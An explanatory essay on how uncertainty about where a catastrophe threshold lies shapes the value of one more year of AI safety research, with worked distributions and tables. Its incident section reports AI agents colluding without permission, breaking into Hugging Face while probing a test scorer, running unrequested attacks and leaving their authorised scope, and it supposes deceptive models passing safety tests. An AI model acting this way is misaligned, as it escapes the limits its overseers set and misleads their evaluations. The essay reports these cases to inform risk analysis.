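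Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not undermine cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies does. The formula gives a reason for this. Making the loss uncertain without changing its average leaves the expected value of a chip unchanged, but making the threshold uncertain divides the loss by the width of the range of possible thresholds.

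In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values, as is the case for anyone dealing with a real threshold. Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds could help, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that signs of an approaching climate threshold may be unreliable or come too late to act on.

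### Checking a proposed distribution

Someone who proposes a distribution for an uncrossed threshold should be able to show how the result changes under five checks. The figures below are for the lake after it has already lost 100 extra fish and, unless stated otherwise, for a crash that would be noticeable immediately.

1. Change the units. Moving from an even spread over numbers to an even spread over orders of magnitude raises the chance for the next fish from 0.0011 to 0.0043. If the conclusion survives only one of these figures, the proposer needs a reason for that scale.

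2. Change the range. Raising the upper limit from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the uniform figure to 0.0001 but only halves the log-uniform one, to 0.0022. Someone who has little idea of the upper limit should therefore be especially wary of a uniform distribution.

3. Put some weight on there being no threshold, and update it. Suppose that the fisher began with even odds that no catch could crash the stock, and otherwise had a log-uniform distribution from 1 to 1,000. Coming through 100 extra fish safely raises her credence in there being no threshold to 75 percent, and the chance for the next fish is then 0.0011, the same as under a uniform distribution with no such doubt.

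4. Ask what a crossing would have looked like by now. If it would take ten years to show and the catch rose last year, she should hardly have updated at all. The same applies, to a lesser degree, if the threshold moves from year to year.

5. Compare the width of the distribution with the distance to the final total. If new research narrowed a uniform range from 101–1,000 to 101–200, the chance that the next fish is pivotal would rise from 1 in 900 to 1 in 100 if the others stop at 100. If they go on to 500, it would fall to zero.

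## Which distributions are reasonable for AI catastrophe

The lake has one unknown threshold, but people who worry about AI catastrophe usually have two in mind. One is the level of capability or exposure (how many powerful systems are running and what they can reach) beyond which catastrophe follows. The other is the amount of safety work that would be enough to prevent catastrophe. A company that trains a stronger system moves the world towards the first threshold, and a researcher who works on making such systems safe moves it towards the second.

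### A level of capability and an amount of work

The capability threshold resembles the lake after 100 extra fish, because the strongest systems have reached some level without a catastrophe and developers keep raising that level. The hazard rate therefore applies. Choosing a scale is the hard part. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the systems complete half the time. METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

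Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is a task length between 16 hours and 16,000 hours (about eight years of full-time work). Under a log-uniform distribution, the threshold has a 10 percent chance of falling in each of the range's ten doublings. Under a uniform distribution over hours, it has a 0.1 percent chance of falling in the first doubling. The choice of distribution therefore changes the estimated risk of that doubling a hundredfold, and task length may not be the quantity that matters. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated that a stricter version of METR's measure doubles about every four months. At that pace, systems would pass through the whole range in about three and a half years.

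The hazard rate doesn't suit safety work, because nobody can see whether today's work would be enough for systems that don't exist yet. We therefore can't rule out that the threshold is below the present total. With fusion, by contrast, the lack of a working reactor shows that engineers haven't yet done enough.

The calculation should also use the total work researchers will have done when dangerous systems arrive, not today's total. Forecasts of that date differ by decades. In July 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave 2050 as the median expert's date, using a demanding definition and assuming that such systems arrive before 2100. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (April 2026) puts the field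 at 1,000 to 2,000 researchers. If the field stays at 1,500 people, they will add about 9,000 researcher-years by October 2032 and 35,000 by 2050.

### Difficulty of an unknown order of magnitude

People who set research priorities have had to guess at such requirements for other problems. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a threshold D. Spending D resources solves the problem, and spending less achieves nothing. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values. Such problems need to be solved only once, so there are rarely similar tasks from which to estimate D.

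A person who knew nothing about the scale of D would want a distribution that has the same form in any units, which leads to a power law. If she has spent z resources without finding a solution, and would have noticed one, the chance that the next unit brings one is α/z, where a larger α means an easier problem. Cotton-Barratt thinks few people are quite this ignorant. The power law also implies that a solution might turn up at any minute, and it assigns no probability to the problem having no solution.

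He therefore proposes a looser test of deep uncertainty, which is that there should be no number X such that we are more than about 30 percent confident that D lies between X and 10X. Beliefs that pass the test should form a smooth curve on a logarithmic scale, usually with one peak. He approximates the curve with a flat box from x, the least amount that might plausibly be enough, to y, the greatest. The chance that one more unit is pivotal at a total of z is then

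1/(z × ln(y/x)).

This is the log-uniform distribution again, with the same gain from every doubling of the total. Cotton-Barratt admits that the box is crude, but in his example it stays within about a factor of two of the true curve over the central range. The box fails when people know something about either end. If part of the job is routine and takes 1,000 units, no smaller total can be enough, and much of the credence may fall just above 1,000. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, credence spikes at that number.

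AI safety might also be a collection of problems, a case Cotton-Barratt considers in a follow-up post on whole fields of research. If each solution removes part of the risk, there are many thresholds and the situation is more like the butcher's counter. If a single unsolved problem is enough for catastrophe, there is one threshold, and he warns that one sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty.

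### From very easy to impossible

The ends of the box are especially hard to place for AI. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, says that building safe advanced systems could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, because the company's researchers find it difficult to predict how even the next few systems will behave. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, no effort is enough, and people should not build very advanced systems at all.

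One more year of research can be pivotal only in the intermediate scenarios. It makes no difference if the optimists are right, because far less research is needed than will be done anyway, or if the pessimists are right, because no amount would be enough. Anthropic therefore aims its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios.

Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* divides the same range by which technique would be enough to make powerful systems act as people intend. At level 1, systems behave well by default. At level 2, human feedback is enough, and at level 6, overseers also need tools that show what happens inside a system. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the method behind all current systems, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Martin stresses that the levels only rank difficulty, and suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

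Assigning 10 percent credence to each of Martin's levels doesn't by itself give a distribution over amounts of work. The distribution is roughly log-uniform up to level 9 if each level takes a fixed multiple of the work for the one before, and uniform if each takes the same extra amount. The levels are also a reason to doubt that the distribution has a single peak. Cotton-Barratt expects a single peak unless people have distinct ideas about how someone will solve the problem, and the levels are a list of such ideas. Credence could cluster around the amount of work each technique takes, although the clusters would blur together for anyone unsure of those amounts by a factor of several.

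Martin also points out that an inadequate technique can make a system look safe and more useful without making it safe. The same research therefore helps if alignment is easy but may do harm if it is hard. Calculating only the chance that a researcher-year is pivotal leaves out the possibility that it makes the outcome worse.

### The flat part of an S-shaped curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more confident than Anthropic. He pictures the chance of survival as an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs steeply, and levels off near certainty. In 2022 he placed the world far out on the flat lower end. He expects companies to continue despite warnings, and thinks safety methods will have to work on systems that nobody could fully test beforehand.

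The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic, and a logistic curve for success amounts to a threshold with a bell-like distribution whose tails are thicker than a normal curve's. If P is the present chance of success, a small amount of progress q, measured in log odds, raises it by

q × P × (1 − P).

At an even chance the gain is q/4. It is about 1/25 as large at a chance of 1 percent, and about 1/250,000 as large at one in a million. Yudkowsky recommends judging projects by how much they improve the log odds, since people who disagree about the starting chance would then give a project the same score. That is useful for comparing projects, but their expected impact still depends on the starting chance. Doubling the odds raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent, but a 1 percent chance only to about 2 percent.

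One could reply that nobody should be so sure, but Yudkowsky argues that surprises in new and dangerous engineering usually make the job harder. This matters because widening a distribution only upwards, towards requirements that no one will ever reach, does not make one more researcher-year more likely to be pivotal. That chance rises only if someone puts more credence on requirements that people might actually meet.

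MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and listed policy as its first objective, since governments now seemed more likely to regulate. This makes sense if the research required is far more than researchers will finish in time, because another year of research would then barely change the chance of success. A halt to development would keep AI capability below the threshold for catastrophe and give researchers more time.

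### Risk that falls smoothly

Some models have no threshold. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, lets the risk of extinction fall gradually as society spends more on safety. Let δ₀ be the risk with no spending, φ the share of it that spending can remove, x total spending, and α the effectiveness of that spending. The remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

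In the base case the initial risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable half. Spending the first hundredth of a year's GDP then lowers the risk by about 35 in a million. We would get the same figures from a sharp threshold whose location is exponentially distributed, with a probability of 1 − φ that no amount is enough. So the expected effect of a small contribution is the same whether the risk declines smoothly or drops sharply at an unknown threshold, as with the blurred boundary of the lake.

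Jones finds that the best policy in the base case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and that at least 1 percent is worth spending in most scenarios. These results depend on how effective the money is, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. If the risk is low and the money ineffective, the best amount to spend can be zero.

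*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) replaces the fixed requirement with luck. An agent divides effort among approaches that may or may not be good, and a good approach succeeds at a rate that depends on the unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt had guessed that luck would not change his estimates much, and a simple calculation supports him. If our credence about the rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, then after z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/(z + b), where b is a constant. When z is large, this is close to his α/z.

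### One more researcher-year

Suppose researchers will have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by the time it has to be good enough. The table gives the chance that one more researcher-year is pivotal under four beliefs about how much work is required. The total and the distributions are invented, since nobody has measured either. The bell curves are over powers of ten and centred on 10^5.5, or about 316,000 researcher-years.

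| Belief about the requirement | Chance that 10,000 researcher-years are enough | Chance that one more is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 33% | 1 in 69,000 |
| Uniform from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 1 million |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.25 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 7% | 1 in 178,000 |

The chance in the first row is 1/(10,000 × ln 1,000). It would rise to 1 in 46,000 if we could tell that the first 10,000 had not been enough. For the bell curves, which are drawn over powers of ten, the chance is the curve's height at 4 (10,000 is 10⁴) divided by 10,000 × ln 10. The narrow curve means being about two-thirds confident that the requirement is between 178,000 and 562,000, and the wide curve means being equally confident that it is between 32,000 and 3.2 million.

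If a million researcher-years were certain to be enough, each one's equal share of the credit would be 1 in a million. The log-uniform distribution gives about 14 times that share, and the narrow bell curve gives about a millionth of it. Large stakes don't make up for the difference. If the catastrophe would otherwise certainly kill all eight billion people, a 1 in 178,000 chance of preventing it would save 45,000 lives in expectation, while a 1 in 1 trillion chance would save less than a hundredth of a life.

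*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the share of a problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between problems. The two bell curves have the same centre and the same total, yet their results differ by a factor of about five million, so the claim depends heavily on the assumptions in the title. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* states the main assumption, that tractability stays constant however much people have already spent. This assumption implies logarithmic returns, and a narrow curve violates it.

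The narrow curve is far too confident for a problem of unknown difficulty by Cotton-Barratt's test, because it puts 95 percent of its credence within a single tenfold range. The wide curve also fails, with 38 percent in that range. The narrowest bell curve that passes has a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 1 in 146,000.

Someone who believes the narrow curve may still be unsure how many researcher-years the field will complete before the work has to be good enough. If her credence about that total also follows a bell curve in powers of ten, centred on 10,000 with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the chance rises from 1 in 1 trillion to about 1 in 16 million. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the total reaches something like 100,000.

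She may also doubt the curve. If she gives a credence of 1 in 10 to the log-uniform distribution, one more researcher-year has at least a 1 in 690,000 chance of being pivotal, whatever she believes with the other 90 percent. Her overall estimate is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the log-uniform figure multiplied by her credence in that distribution. A pessimist like Yudkowsky could say that even 1 in 10 is too high. At a credence of 1 in 100, the chance is still about 1 in 7 million, and for it to be one in trillions he would have to be nearly certain that the requirement is out of reach.

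The same arithmetic applies to people who doubt that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, Jones's base case, should divide every figure in the last column by a hundred. That greatly changes how safety research compares with other causes, but the figure is close to zero only for someone who is almost sure there is no danger.

### Lines in a company's safety framework

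OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. OpenAI chose where to set that level, and it is meant to prompt precautions before anything goes badly wrong. Similarly, if a village council sets a limit of fifty extra fish, the 51st fish breaks the rule, but the stock might crash at 41 or at 400.

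Companies also apply their thresholds under uncertainty. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as High, the level below Critical, as a precaution. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." A model can therefore be dangerous without crossing a threshold, and precautions may keep a model that has crossed one from doing much harm.

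By early October, Astra had been available to customers for about five weeks without a catastrophe, which is weak evidence about where the capability threshold lies. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, so capability rose much further than exposure did.

### Incidents and forecasts

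The clearest sign that dangerous abilities are close came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. AI takeover scenarios often require systems to coordinate without permission and ignore the limits of their task, and these agents did both. But their aim was narrow and people brought them under control, so the incident doesn't show how much more capability a catastrophe would take.

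More capable models also seem to carry out more unrequested attacks. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of Astra, with its safety filters for hacking switched off, completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that went back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. If people can take weeks or months to notice an ordinary break-in, a quiet period soon after a new model appears is only weak evidence that the model is below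 the capability threshold, as with the lake that crashes ten years after crossing its threshold.

These incidents should lower anyone's credence in the easiest levels of alignment, since developers had trained these models to behave well and they still broke out of bounds. The incidents do less to distinguish the middle levels from the hardest, because we would expect visible misbehaviour at either. Good behaviour would also be weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing every safety test if alignment is easy, and an 80 percent chance if it is hard, because a deceptive model would mostly pass. Someone who starts at even odds and sees the model pass every test should be only 53 percent confident that alignment is easy.

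Expert forecasts don't support a narrow distribution either. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if the world makes a thorough effort to prevent it and 75 percent if there is almost no dedicated effort. We can read this as a rough distribution for the effort required, with a 25 percent chance that almost none is enough, a 7 percent chance that even the best plan falls short, and a 68 percent chance that the requirement lies in between. Large increases in effort could therefore reduce the risk a great deal. However, Greenblatt's plans differ mainly in how much companies and governments support the work, so one more researcher doesn't move the world far along that scale.

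### Estimates for one more career

Some people have tried to estimate the effect of a single career directly. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, as its unit. The post warns that its models are extremely naive and assume a risk above 20 percent. The table compares the post's figures with those in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*.

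| Estimate | Assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms*, logarithmic | 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 for the next person after 350 |
| *Microdooms*, linear | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people cuts it by 10 points | 10 for each new person |
| *Microdooms*, existing field | The present 350 people already cut it by 10 points | 286 on average |
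| *Estimates*, median case | 2,500 people have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5 points | 10 on average |
| *Estimates*, low case | 10,000 people have a 1% chance of cutting it by 1 point | 0.01 on average |

The estimate of 49 microdooms comes from the log-uniform formula. With a range of 1 to 100,000 people and a present total of 350, the next person has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being pivotal, and a fifth of that is about 49 in a million. Under the same model, the first 350 people have already cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, an average of 290 microdooms each, which is about six times the marginal effect. At the field's more recent size of one to two thousand people, the formula gives between 9 and 17 microdooms for the next person.

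The post concludes that, under every model, one more professional would avert at least one microdoom. But each model assumes either that returns are spread over a wide range or that the work already done has paid off, so the models' agreement is not independent evidence. A narrow distribution far from the total would give a figure thousands of times smaller, and the low case in the table is already a thousandth of the median case.

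*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* is a useful warning about such calculations. Its author, a first-year university student who used a language model to help find sources, assumed that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 5 percent and admitted that nobody has measured this effect. The author later could not say where the 0.75 percent estimate of the risk itself had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. A sceptic can fairly object that such results depend on a chosen curve with little evidence behind it. That is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't support an impact near zero any more than a large one.

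### What would justify a narrow distribution

Richard's T-shirt customer could be confident because she had years of monthly sales figures. Nobody can have such a record for a catastrophe that would happen only once, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt contrasts research with proofreading, where someone who has done a few pages can predict how long the whole book will take. If safety researchers repeatedly forecast the work needed to remove a particular fault, such as cheating on tests, and were usually right to within a factor of two, their forecasts for harder faults would start to deserve the same trust. There is little sign of this yet. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI cancelled a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its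 authorised scope.

Theory could also narrow the range. A proof that no method can control a system much more capable than its overseers would move credence toward the view that no amount of work is enough. A method that kept working on each stronger generation of systems, for reasons that researchers understood and had predicted, would put the amount of work needed close to what they had already done. Pessimists have arguments for the first conclusion and optimists have arguments for the second, but neither side has such a result.

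The best evidence that AI is far from the capability threshold would be a clear inability. A system that fails at most tasks longer than an hour is unlikely to carry out a plan that takes months. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded half the time at 60-minute tasks. In early 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time at tasks of 16 hours or more. METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.
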